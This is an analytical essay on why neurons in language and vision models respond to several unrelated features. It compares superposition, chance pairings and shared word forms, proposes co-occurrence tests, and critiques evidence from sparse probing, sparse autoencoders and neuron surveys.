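Superposition, chance pairings, shared word forms and facets of a single meaning can all produce neurons whose features rarely appear together. To tell these causes apart, we need to measure how rarely the features appear together and choose a baseline for comparison.

### Joint rate and lift

The lift of two features is their joint rate (the share of inputs on which both are active) divided by the product of their separate rates. Independent features have a lift of 1, and features that are active together less often than expected by chance have a lift below 1. Joint rate and lift can give very different results, as these invented pairs show.

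| | Two common features | Two rare features |
|---|---|---|
| How often each is active | 30% | 0.01% |
| Joint rate if independent | 9% | 0.000001% |
| Actual joint rate | 6% | 0.0001% |
| Lift | 0.67 | 100 |
| How often A is present when B is | 20% | 1% |

The common features appear together on 60,000 of every million inputs, even though this is less often than chance predicts. The rare features appear together on only one input in a million, which is a hundred times as often as chance predicts.

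The loss depends on the joint rate. When two features shared one linear unit with opposite signs, the expected squared error was twice the joint rate. By that calculation, interference cancels 40% of the benefit of representing B in the common pair, but only 2% in the rare pair. Ranking pairs by lift would wrongly predict that the common features share a neuron and the rare ones stay apart.

If the features in two pairs have matching individual rates, the ratio of the pairs' joint rates equals the ratio of their lifts, so either measure gives the same comparison. Lift also shows whether the features in a pair appear together more or less often than expected by chance.

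Correlation is less suitable. *MetaSAEs* (2026), a study of how often latents are active together, uses the correlation φ because it adjusts for how often each latent is active, but notes that latents that are never active trivially have a φ of about 0. Correlation also barely shows when rare features appear together less often than chance. If two features are each active on 0.01% of inputs and never appear together, their φ is −0.0001, almost the same as for independent features.

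*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* argues that joint probability matters rather than correlation, though for the latents of sparse autoencoders. Its worked example has three features, i, j and k, and two latents. The autoencoder can represent j and k and drop i. Or it can keep one latent for k and merge i and j in the other, which is active only when both are present. If p with a list of features means the probability that exactly those features are active, merging gives the lower error when

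p(ij) + p(ijk) > p(j) + p(jk)

The left side is the probability that i and j are both present, and the right side is the probability that j is present without i. So merging helps when i is present in more than half of the inputs that contain j. If the features are independent and each is active on 60% of inputs, merging helps even though the correlation is zero. If each is active on 1% of inputs and i is present in 40% of the inputs that contain j, the correlation is 0.39 and merging does not help. Strictly, then, whether merging helps depends on how the joint probability compares with the probability that j appears without i.

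The threshold for two features on a linear unit was also one half, but in the opposite direction. The merged latent makes errors when only one of its features is present, so it suits features that often appear together, while the shared unit makes errors when both are present, so it suits features that rarely do. The paper supports measuring joint rates, but its prediction about which features get combined does not apply to neurons in superposition.

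### What random mixing looks like

Suppose a layer represents 10,000 features, divided into 100 topics of 100, and features from different topics never appear together. If a neuron mixes two features at random, 9,900 of the 9,999 candidates for its second feature belong to other topics, so about 99% of such neurons would mix features that never appear together. Among neurons that mix four random features, 94% would have no two from the same topic, and among those that mix ten, 63% would.

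Random mixing would make 99% of polysemantic neurons combine features from different topics, so a survey that found this percentage would not support superposition. Evidence for superposition would be fewer same-topic pairs than chance predicts. Among 300 two-feature neurons, random mixing would produce about three such pairs, with a 5% chance of producing none. If superposition halved the number of same-topic pairs, a survey would need more than 2,000 neurons to detect the difference reliably. A few striking examples, such as the neuron for cats and cars, are not enough to settle the question.

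*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) measured how much the neurons for one Python construct overlapped with those for another, across all 14,196 possible pairs from a list of 169 constructs. It then grouped the constructs by this overlap and tested the groups against chance by comparing them with 1,000 random reshufflings of the category labels. Built-in exceptions and warnings formed groups that chance would not explain, while most grammatical categories did not. Among pairs from different categories, the overlap was greatest between constructs that do the same job, such as the delete statement and the function delattr.

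This comparison concerns categories, so it does not measure whether a neuron's features appear together less often than expected by chance. The method would also work for joint rates if one shuffled which features belong to which neurons, kept the number of features per neuron fixed, and recalculated the joint rates after each shuffle.

### How much text a test needs

If two independent features are each active on one token in 10,000, they are both active on one token in 100 million. Gurnee and colleagues used 300 million tokens to chart what one polysemantic neuron responds to. In a sample of that size, we would expect this to happen three times.

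| How often each feature is active | Expected coincidences in 300 million tokens | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 97% |

Finding no co-occurrences is therefore weak evidence that two features appear together less often than expected by chance. Among 1,000 independent pairs in the middle row, about 50 would show no co-occurrences.

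Pooling pairs makes a shortfall much easier to detect. Those 1,000 pairs should produce 3,000 coincidences in total, with a standard deviation of about 55, so even a 10% shortfall would be clear. But this treats tokens as independent draws, and a word that appears once in a document is likely to appear again. It is safer to resample whole documents, which gives wider and more accurate error bars. The average lift can also mislead. If 999 pairs have a lift of 0.9 and one has a lift of 500, the average is 1.4, although nearly every pair co-occurs less often than chance.

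Two features may also share a topic, and so appear in the same documents, without ever being active on the same token. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) measures how often a latent is active in both of two adjacent chunks of a document, and compares this with the rate for pairs of chunks of similar length from different documents. (It calls the difference between the two rates "lift", whereas lift here is a ratio.) For two features on a neuron, it could similarly help to compare how often both are active on the same token with how often they are active on different tokens of the same document.

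Superposition makes its weakest predictions about the pairs that are hardest to measure, because rare, independent features interfere so little. As noted earlier, avoidance should be clearest in neurons that combine a common feature and a rare one, so a test should start there. These pairs also supply more data. If A is active on 10% of tokens and B on one in 10,000, and the two are independent, we would expect both to be active on 3,000 of 300 million tokens.

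Among pairs of rare features, it makes more sense to look for very high lifts than for low ones. If each feature appears on one token in 10,000, a lift of 1,000 means that A is present on 10% of the tokens where B appears, which in the linear-unit example removes 20% of the benefit of representing B. If superposition keeps co-occurring features apart, such pairs should be unusually scarce on shared neurons.

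### The trouble with "unrelated"

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* reserves the word "polysemantic" for neurons whose features are unrelated, but people judge whether two things are related partly by whether they go together. When a neuron mixes features that often appear together, people tend to describe the mixture as one broader feature, as with the neuron for "December" and "Christmas". Choosing neurons labeled "polysemantic" therefore selects for features that rarely co-occur.

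This could produce a large apparent effect where none exists. Suppose 1,000 neurons each mix two features at random, and in 100 of them the features often appear together. Annotators describe 80 of those 100, and 45 of the other 900, as responding to one broad feature. That leaves 875 neurons labeled polysemantic, of which 20 (2.3%) mix features that often appear together, compared with 10% of the original 1,000.

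A better approach is to list features beforehand and count every neuron that responds to at least two of them, whether or not those features are related. Any such list will include pairs like "dog" and "pet" that appear together trivially because their meanings overlap. Annotators can remove these pairs if they see only the descriptions, don't know which pairs share a neuron, and apply the same rule to the control pairs.

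The available automatic scores of polysemanticity look unreliable, although they would avoid human judgement. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* tested nine of them on autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma. According to its theory, if one autoencoder activates fewer latents than another and also reconstructs its input more accurately, its latents must be more mixed. A score is wrong when it ranks such a pair the other way, which a random score would do half the time. For one type of autoencoder, a score based on a language model's descriptions of the latents was wrong for 89% of pairs, while the best score, based on sparse probing, was wrong for 35%. The theory describes the best achievable autoencoders, however, so some of these apparent mistakes may come from imperfect training.

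### Designing the test

The features must come from a source other than the neurons under test. If a researcher infers them from the inputs that most activate a neuron, that neuron has already influenced which features are tested. Labelled text is the safest source, though it covers relatively few features.

Sparse autoencoders offer many more, but co-occurrence between features affects what they learn. *A is for Absorption* (2024) trained one on four artificial features, and it recovered all four when they were independent. When one feature was active only alongside another, the more common feature's latent switched off whenever the rarer one was present, the same error as in *Broken Latents*.

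This can reverse the result of a co-occurrence test. If one feature appears on 5% of inputs, always alongside another that appears on 25%, their true lift is 4, but the lift measured from such latents is 0. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also found that an autoencoder trained with a different algorithm clearly recovered the true features only when their co-occurrence stayed below a critical level.

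The latents an autoencoder learns also depend on its random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared nine autoencoders with different seeds and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one of them. A minimum precaution when using latents as features is to include only those that appear in several autoencoders.

Next, we need a rule for deciding which features a neuron responds to. For two features A and B, we should measure the neuron's response to B on inputs without A, and its response to A on inputs without B. Comparing its average activation with and without each feature can mistake co-occurrence for a response. Suppose a monosemantic neuron has an activation of 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise. If half the inputs with B also contain A, the neuron's average activation on inputs with B is 0.5, so it seems to respond to B as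 well. This error makes co-occurring features look as if they share neurons, so it could hide a real tendency for them not to.

For every pair of features that shares a neuron, the test needs control pairs that don't share one but have the same two frequencies. Matching frequency may not be enough, because features of similar importance were more likely to be in superposition in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, as Scherlis and colleagues recount. The type of feature matters too. Gurnee and colleagues point out that only one two-word phrase can occur at a given position in a text, so two different phrases have a joint rate of zero whether or not they share a neuron. Comparing pairs of phrases with pairs of ordinary features would show avoidance that has nothing to do with sharing neurons, and comparing them with other pairs of phrases would show no difference.

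The researcher should then repeat the procedure on randomly rotated versions of the layer, with the same number of features per unit. Rotated units may show avoidance too, either because exclusive features have opposite directions or because the selection rule is biased. Only avoidance beyond the level in rotated units is evidence about the neurons themselves.

Training the same network from several random seeds shows whether the same features tend to share a neuron. If each feature were assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, two features that share a neuron in one model would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing one in the next. If 2% of these pairs recurred, that would be twenty times the rate expected by chance.

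Finally, researchers should train the network at several widths, including some with more neurons than features. This is easy in a toy model, where the number of features is known. In a language model, wider layers may also represent more features, so adding neurons may not relieve the shortage of neurons. Shi and colleagues note that a collection of labels does not establish how many features a layer represents, so labelling neurons doesn't solve this problem.

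### What each explanation predicts

The table compares four explanations for neurons that seem to mix unrelated features. "Source" marks a prediction that a named work states or directly supports, and "inference" marks one that follows from the arguments so far but that nobody has established.

| Explanation | Joint rate compared with matched pairs | Do the same pairs recur across seeds? | Effect of adding neurons |
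|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Lower for features that often appear together (source: Elhage and colleagues, for directions); nearly the same for rare, independent features (inference) | Often, if correlations are strong (source: Elhage and colleagues); seldom for rare, independent features (inference) | Sharing disappears once every feature can have its own neuron (inference) |
| Incidental polysemanticity | The same, or lower if training separates features that appear together (inference) | No more than chance (inference) | Shared neurons become fewer in proportion to 1/m, but some remain (source: Lecomte and colleagues, for linear units) |
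| Rotation | The same (inference) | No more than chance if the rotation is arbitrary (inference) | No change (inference) |
| Shared word form | Lower, because one occurrence of a word usually has one meaning (inference) | Yes, if the models use the same vocabulary (inference) | Little change (source: Ait Hou and Hwa, for larger models and dictionaries) |

The superposition row gives the original prediction. The joint rate could instead be higher than for matched pairs where constructive interference dominates, as in narrow layers with strong weight decay.

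The evidence for the last cell is indirect. Ait Hou and Hwa compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 latents and found that nearly the same share of latents in each failed to distinguish a word's meanings. Such latents need not be word detectors, and a larger dictionary is not the same as a wider layer.

No single column is enough to identify superposition. A low joint rate would count against rotation, but shared word forms also predict a low rate, and so does incidental polysemanticity if training separates some of the chance pairs. Researchers can control for word forms by excluding pairs of features that are meanings of the same word. Layer width is then the best way to distinguish superposition from incidental polysemanticity. By the n²/4m law, a layer with twice as many neurons as features should still contain chance pairs, but a shortage of neurons cannot explain sharing in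 such a layer.

Even if a network passed all these tests, they would show only that sharing a neuron correlates with rarely appearing together. Changing the training data could test whether rare co-occurrence causes the sharing. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* suggests controlling the meaning of training data as a way to measure interpretability, and the same idea would work here. One could make chosen pairs of features appear together more often, without changing how often each feature appears, and retrain the network from the same seeds. If co-occurrence discourages features from sharing neurons, those pairs should share neurons less often than before, while the other pairs should share them about as often as they did.

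## Sparse probing evidence from language models

The most detailed early evidence on single neurons in language models comes from Gurnee and colleagues. They studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. The smallest has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000. Even the largest was less than a tenth the size of the leading models of 2023. They searched the models for over 100 features in ten categories, such as the language of a text, parts of speech, LaTeX formatting and the occupations of people named in the text.

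### How a sparse probe works

A sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most k neurons to predict whether a feature is present. To train one, researchers record a layer's activations on examples with and without the feature, choose k neurons, and fit a weight for each neuron and an overall threshold. They then test the probe on held-out examples. When k is 1, the probe is a threshold on a single neuron, so a good score means that this neuron alone detects the feature in the test data.

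Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because a layer of the largest Pythia model has 16,384 of them, which form more than 700 billion groups of three. Gurnee and colleagues compared several methods, including one that can provably find the best choice among 50 preselected neurons. A much simpler method, which ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs with and without the feature, did nearly as well. The single neurons it selected scored 0.83 in the best layer, averaged across models and features, compared with 0.57 for random neurons.

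This score, called F1, combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of inputs flagged by the probe that contain the feature. Recall (R) is the share of inputs containing the feature that the probe flags. F1 is 2PR/(P + R).

Precision and recall are more informative separately. A neuron with high recall but low precision responds to nearly every instance of the feature and also to other things, so it may be polysemantic or may represent a broader feature. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for passive verbs, they found a neuron that responded to all of them, but also to neighbouring prepositions. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents a narrower feature. For example, when they probed for verbs, they found a neuron that responded to most verbs but not to passive ones.

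Precision also depends on which negative examples the researchers include. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for detecting the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which are so rare in a random sample of other text that they barely affected the score.

### Neurons for two-word phrases

A language model receives "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something quite different from its parts. Some layer has to combine them, and Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that do this. They chose 21 such phrases, including "prime factors", "credit card" and "blood pressure". For each phrase they collected about 2,000 short passages that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended with a different word followed by its second word. The probes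 used only the activations at the last token.

This design controls for one rival explanation of polysemantic neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that many neurons that seem to mix concepts really respond to a word form. A neuron that responded to "security" in any context would do badly on this test.

For each phrase, many single neurons passed almost perfectly. But when Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on a much wider range of text, these neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated n-grams (short sequences of tokens). One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant".

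An invented example shows how a neuron can do so well on the first test and still be highly polysemantic. Suppose it responds to 1,900 of the 2,000 passages with the phrase and to 100 of the 8,000 without it, so its precision and recall are both 95%. Suppose also that in ordinary text, the phrase ends at one token in 100,000 and the neuron is active on one token in 1,000. In 300 million tokens, the neuron is then active 300,000 times, but only about 2,850 of these activations are for the phrase, which puts its precision below 1%.

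A neuron's strongest activations can also be misleading. In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of the 20 strongest examples for the "prime factors" neuron were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at these might well have called it a monosemantic neuron for a German word fragment.

A few of these neurons can together identify a phrase that none of them identifies alone. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one layer that all respond more strongly to "social security" than to either word in other combinations. Each also responds to unrelated inputs, some more strongly than to the phrase. But the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

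This works if the three neurons have little else in common. Suppose each has an activation of 1 for "social security" and up to 1.5 for other n-grams, but no other n-gram activates more than one of them. Their activations then sum to 3 for "social security" and at most 1.5 for anything else, so a later layer can detect the phrase with a threshold of 2.

### Evidence from random mixtures and weights

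Gurnee and colleagues support their interpretation with two further measurements. First, as noted earlier, single neurons predicted the phrases better than random mixtures of neurons did. Usually one to five neurons stood out for each phrase, and many weaker ones were still useful. Second, the probes' error fell steadily as neurons were added, until extra neurons stopped helping. They suggest that the number of neurons at that point may indicate how many the model uses for a phrase.

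The second measurement concerns the weights. An appendix describes how to place any number n of features in a plane and read them back without error, if exactly one is present at a time. The directions are evenly spaced around a circle, as in the pentagon example, and a ReLU follows each readout. Each direction needs a squared length of 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)), and each readout needs a bias of 1 minus that squared length. As n increases, the squared length grows quickly and the bias becomes more negative.

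| Features in the plane | Length of each direction | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.45 |
| 10 | 2.3 | −4.2 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 |

Large input weights with strongly negative biases could therefore be a sign of superposition. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the two for every neuron in all seven models and found that the early layers clearly stood out. They concluded that the first quarter of layers probably uses much more superposition than the rest.

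This evidence is weaker than the phrase experiment. The construction describes features stored in linear units, not in neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that something other than superposition could explain the weights. Phrase detection itself is one possible explanation. A neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1), where x and y indicate the two words of a phrase, needs the negative bias to activate only when both words are present. Early layers might therefore have negative biases even if every phrase had its own neuron.

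### Phrases never coincide

Two different two-word phrases can't end at the same token, so their joint rate is always zero. N-grams of different lengths can end at the same token only if the longer one ends with the shorter one, as "social security" ends with "security", which makes them related. If a neuron responds to 100 unrelated phrases, all 4,950 pairs therefore have a joint rate of zero, but the same would be true of 100 unrelated phrases chosen at random.

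Gurnee and colleagues expected to find phrases in superposition partly because phrases are mutually exclusive, so they cannot interfere with each other by occurring at the same time. Phrases are also either present or absent, so a neuron can detect them with a sharp threshold. The results fit this prediction, but it covers only which kinds of features a network puts in superposition, not which phrases share a neuron, because all pairs of phrases are equally exclusive.

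Pairs of phrases could still differ in how many neurons they share. In the example with three neurons per phrase, a second phrase that excited two of the same neurons could bring the sum up to 3 and look just like "social security". A network might therefore avoid giving two phrases too many of the same neurons, though random assignment would nearly always avoid this too. Suppose a layer has 8,192 neurons, as in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, and each of 100,000 phrases is assigned three neurons at random. Each neuron then responds to about 37 phrases, but fewer than 3% of phrases share two or more neurons with any other phrase.

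The phrase neurons are therefore what superposition predicts, but we would also expect them if initialization and training had paired phrases by chance. Even a perfect measurement of co-occurrence could not distinguish these explanations, because co-occurrence would be zero in both cases.

Features that can be present at the same token would provide a better test. For example, a token can be capitalized, part of a proper noun and in a French text at once. Gurnee and colleagues probed for many features of this kind, and 100 features form 4,950 pairs, although many of those pairs are mutually exclusive too, such as noun and verb. But they tested each feature separately and used different texts for different categories. To measure how often features occur together, someone would have to label the same text for all the features and then find which ones share neurons.

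### Are there more features than neurons?

Twenty-one phrases are far fewer than the 2,048 neurons in one layer of the smallest Pythia model, so the study does not show that any layer represents more features than it has neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that it was not meant to. Gurnee and colleagues rely instead on the argument described earlier, that GPT-3 has probably learned more people's names than it has neurons.

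If this argument is right, some neurons must be polysemantic, and chance pairings in a layer with enough neurons for every feature cannot fully explain why. But the argument doesn't establish which features share a neuron, because a layer with too few neurons could still combine its features at random.

Comparing model sizes doesn't settle the matter either. The largest model has eight times as many neurons per layer as the smallest. If models spread phrases over several polysemantic neurons because they are short of neurons, we might expect larger models to use fewer neurons for each phrase. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised that probes for phrases needed about as many neurons in large models as in small ones. This could mean that a shortage is not the main reason, but larger models also seem to learn more rare features, so they may be just as short of neurons.

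### Superposition or composition

When a probe does badly with one neuron and well with several, the cause may be superposition, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that the feature may instead be composed of simpler ones. For example, a probe for athletes might need five neurons because the network has a separate neuron for each of five sports, and "athlete" is the union of these.

To tell whether a feature such as "athlete" is a union of narrower features or is in superposition, Gurnee and colleagues propose checking whether the neurons that respond to it are active together. If it is a union, each athlete should activate only the neuron for their own sport, whereas if it is in superposition, the same athlete should activate several of the neurons. This test concerns several neurons that respond to one feature, not whether several features of one neuron appear together. Gurnee and colleagues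 found separate neurons for different kinds of athletes, but most of them responded to anything connected with the sport, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

The "social security" neurons pass this check, since all three respond to the same phrase. But the check cannot rule out an intersection of monosemantic neurons. For example, the network may represent a living female soccer player with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. All three would be active together, and the probe would need all of them, although each is monosemantic. Shi and colleagues note that the phrase experiment does not rule this out. I think an intersection is unlikely to fully explain the "social security" neurons, because each also responds to many unrelated n-grams, and an intersection would require some property that unites those n-grams.

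### Neurons for French and Go code

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for neurons that might each represent only one feature. They expected these features to be contexts, meaning properties of a whole passage, such as being in French or containing Python code. They trained the probes on activations averaged over each passage, then checked the neurons they found token by token. One neuron was active on nearly all French tokens and on little else. Another responded to the word "return" only in programs written in Go, although many programming languages use that word.

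Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the models use these neurons by setting one neuron at a time to zero and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. In the smallest model, removing one French neuron increased the loss on French text by 8% on average and had almost no effect on other text. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2%. Shi and colleagues note that such a small effect limits what we can conclude about the neuron's importance in the largest model. Other neurons in that model may perform much of the same function.

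Gurnee and colleagues give several reasons why French gets its own neuron when "social security" does not. Context helps a model predict almost every token in a passage, so an error about it harms many predictions. Contexts may also overlap, unlike phrases. A model often has to infer the context from many small clues, so it may represent "this is French" as a matter of degree, which makes interference harder to filter out.

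The contrast fits the theory, but phrases and contexts differ in all these respects at once, so it doesn't show which of them matters. Exclusivity alone doesn't explain it. A token is hardly ever part of both French prose and Go code, so those two features could share a neuron with little simultaneous interference. The importance of context more plausibly explains why they don't, since the most important features also got their own neurons in the toy models.

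Gurnee and colleagues stress that these neurons may not be monosemantic either. Suppose 1% of a sample of 300 million tokens is French, and the French neuron also responds to a feature that appears on one token in a million. The neuron would be active on about 3 million French tokens and 300 others, which a researcher could easily overlook. Overlooking them would matter because such neurons are the best place to test the prediction about co-occurrence.

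Gurnee and colleagues suggest searching for such rare features among the strongest activations in text that contains little French. This is a sensible way to show that a neuron is polysemantic, but it would bias a test of co-occurrence because it would miss rare features that appear mostly in French text, where the neuron's response to French would mask them.

### Evidence since 2025

Later work supports the claim that early layers combine tokens into larger units, a process researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites the phrase neurons as evidence for it. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested detokenization in twelve models from eight families. They split words that a model normally reads as one token into several tokens and measured how closely the model's later activations matched those for the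 intact word.

In Llama-2-7B, the attention part of an early layer first carried information from the first piece of the word to the last. The part of the layer that contains the neurons then combined the information from both pieces. All twelve models showed these two steps, mostly within the first 6 to 30% of their layers, which roughly matches where Gurnee and colleagues found signs of superposition. However, Busigin and Pinter intervened on whole layers and attention heads, so their results do not show whether single neurons respond to many words. They also studied only words with a single-token form, which excludes most names and all phrases.

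In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied individual units in GPT-2, BERT, DistilBERT and Llama-3.2-3B. They call these units neurons, but they are coordinates of the hidden state that passes between layers, so there is less reason to expect features to line up with them than with actual neurons. For each category of text, such as positive film reviews, they selected the 30% of units with the strongest activations. In GPT-2, more than 60% of the units selected for positive reviews were also selected for negative ones.

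The overlap is well above chance, since two random selections of this size would share about 30% of their units. But it is weak evidence of polysemanticity, because a unit that is strongly active on all text would appear in both selections without responding specifically to either category.

Haider and colleagues also found that a unit's activations for different categories often fell into different ranges. Suppressing a unit only within one category's range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to the other categories than switching the unit off entirely. A later layer might therefore use the strength of an activation to distinguish which feature is present. This would only work reliably if the features were exclusive, since two active features could add up to an activation in the wrong range. But each text in these datasets has exactly one label, so the categories have a joint rate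 of zero by design. As with phrases, the data cannot show whether the model is more likely to combine features when they are exclusive.

### A small model with known features

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Sparse Transformer*, and their result seems to contradict the prediction. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. This made the neurons much easier to interpret. To measure this, they had a language model describe what each of 100 neurons responded to, then use the description to guess which new examples would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

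The figure was 67% in an ordinary model of the same width and 57% in one with only 256 neurons per layer. Adding neurons therefore helped much less than forcing them to be sparse. We would expect this if polysemantic neurons can persist even when neurons are not in short supply, but the wider model may also have learned more features.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained a student network with only 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of one sparse layer. This let them treat the layer's 8,192 sparse neurons as known features and see how the student combined them. On average, each student neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 features. One neuron combined features for body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time.

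For each feature, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the activity of every student neuron over the inputs on which the feature was active, and expressed each average as a share of the total. They then measured the distance between the shares for pairs of features, from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. The average distance was about 0.29 for features that appeared together at least 32 times as often as chance predicts, and 0.44 for features that appeared together less often than chance predicts. They conclude that the student uses the same neurons for features that occur together.

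But this measure would give a similar result even if two equally common features, A and B, had separate student neurons, each responding to only one of them.

| How often each feature accompanies the other | Shares of the two neurons when A is active | Shares when B is active | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% and 0% | 0% and 100% | 1 |
| Half the time | 67% and 33% | 33% and 67% | 0.33 |
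| Always | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 0 |

Both neurons are monosemantic in every row, yet the distance falls to zero as the features appear together more often. Korznikov and colleagues' result may therefore reflect how often the features appear together in the stories, whether or not the features share neurons in the student.

It should be possible to correct this with the same models, which Korznikov and colleagues have released. One could measure the student's response to each feature only on inputs without the other feature, and also train a wider student. A student with 16,384 neurons would have two for every feature, so a shortage of neurons could not explain any remaining sharing.

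## Surveys of neurons in vision and language models

In a survey, researchers choose neurons and examine what each one responds to. This can reveal mixtures that nobody expected, such as cats and cars, but someone then has to judge whether the things a neuron responds to are related. Sparse probing, by contrast, finds only features that someone thought to label, because it starts with a feature and looks for neurons that detect it.

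### One neuron, two descriptions

The cat-and-car neuron first appeared in *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about generating images that strongly activate a neuron. A single generated image often shows only one of the things that activate a neuron, so the researchers generated several at once and penalized similarity between them. For this neuron, the images showed cats, foxes and cars.

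Varied images can correct a mistaken description of a neuron. For another neuron, a single image looked like the top of a dog's head, but a varied set suggested that the neuron responded to fur texture. The photographs that activated it included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Someone who saw only the photographs might have concluded that the neuron mixed dogs and spoons. However, the penalty used to vary the images can add things the neuron does not respond to, such as stray eyes.

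Three years later, Olah and colleagues described the cat-and-car neuron slightly differently, and the difference affects whether it fits the prediction.

| Description | Pairs that presumably seldom share a photograph | Pairs that often do |
|---|---|---|
| 2017: cat faces, fox faces, car bodies | All three | None |
| 2020: cat faces, cat legs, car fronts | Cars with either cat feature | Cat faces and cat legs |

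The difficulty with cat faces and cat legs therefore arises only with the 2020 description. Neither article counted how often these things appear together.

A count of how often features appear together would also need a definition of "together". InceptionV1 applies each neuron's weights at many positions in the image, so a cat's face may activate the neuron at one position and its legs at another. These features then need not interfere, just as features on different tokens in a language model need not. Counting by position instead of by image lowers the rate at which any pair appears together, perhaps most of all for parts of the same animal. But each neuron in the next layer may take input from several positions, so interference between neighbouring positions could still matter.

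Other striking examples have the same limitation. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* shows a neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and maybe boats. Researchers also pick such examples because their parts are unrelated, so published ones will tend to combine things that rarely appear together, regardless of how networks mix features in general.

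### Cars among the dog detectors

The remark about cars and dogs that introduced the co-occurrence prediction is based on the weights connecting a car detector to dog detectors in the next layer. Olah and colleagues conclude from these weights that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", since a network that could not distinguish cars from dogs would not have had a separate car neuron to begin with.

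The article conjectures that the mixing saves neurons and does little harm, but it does not measure how often cars and dogs occur together or test whether the layer was short of neurons.

The observation counts against one version of incidental polysemanticity. In the toy model of Lecomte and colleagues, each feature ends up on a single unit, whereas the car feature occupied several neurons. But that model relied on an L1 penalty to concentrate features. Even without such a penalty, random initial weights could have influenced which neurons the car feature spread to.

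It is weaker evidence about why the car feature shares neurons with dogs in particular. InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, and Olah and colleagues note that it has many neurons for dog-related features. If 30% of a layer's neurons detected some part of a dog and the car feature were spread over five neurons at random, it would share at least one neuron with dogs 83% of the time. Better evidence would be that the car feature shares fewer neurons with things that often appear with cars, such as roads and traffic lights, than with other things that have equally many neurons.

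### Labelled concepts in a scene classifier

Estimating how common mixed neurons are requires choosing neurons at random. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, chose at random from the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to recognize scenes such as bathrooms and sports grounds.

Their method uses photographs in which people have labelled each pixel with concepts, 1,105 in all, including scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours. A neuron counts as active on the 0.5% of pixels where its activation is highest. A search then combines concepts using AND, OR and NOT to build a formula that matches those pixels, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The search starts with single concepts, extends the ten best formulas at each step, and stops when the formulas contain ten concepts.

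Longer formulas changed the interpretation of some neurons. The best single-concept description of one neuron was "bullring". The ten-concept formula also included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts, but excluded football fields, so the neuron seems to detect most kinds of sports ground.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons with their formulas and judged for themselves whether each neuron's concepts belonged together.

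| Judgement | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One visual idea, described by related words | 50 | 39% |
| One visual idea, described by seemingly unrelated words | 28 | 22% |
| One concept with an exception | 10 | 8% |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | 31% |

The result depends heavily on how the judge treats the 28 neurons described by seemingly unrelated words. The formula for one was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which the neuron seems to detect, but there was no label for vertical rails. Someone who judged only by the words would have called 68 of the 128 neurons polysemantic, or 53% instead of 31%.

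The formulas also left much of the neurons' behaviour unexplained. Mu and Andreas measured the fit by dividing the number of pixels where the neuron was active and the formula was true by the number where either held. This score averaged 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of ten concepts. If the formula is true on as many pixels as the neuron is active on, a score of 0.099 means that the formula is true on only about 18% of the active pixels. Some neurons judged to have one meaning may therefore have others that the formulas missed.

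The share of neurons that seem to respond to unrelated concepts also depends on how strong an activation has to be to count. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) repeated the inspection with 128 random neurons, but described what each responded to across its whole range of activations. The share was about 85%. Many descriptions were lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", which the paper takes as a sign that the neuron was not detecting anything specific in that range.

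We should expect a higher figure when each neuron has more chances to look mixed. If a neuron's activations were split into five ranges and each range had an independent 31% chance of looking mixed, 84% of neurons would look mixed in at least one range. A test of co-occurrence should therefore fix in advance how strongly a neuron must respond to a feature for the feature to count.

### Counting with image labels

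Mu and Andreas asked whether a neuron's concepts were related, which is a different question from how often they co-occur. The same labelled photographs could be used to count how often concepts appear together. A formula that joins ten concepts with OR contains 45 pairs, so 512 neurons could give up to 23,040 pairs to compare with matched pairs of concepts.

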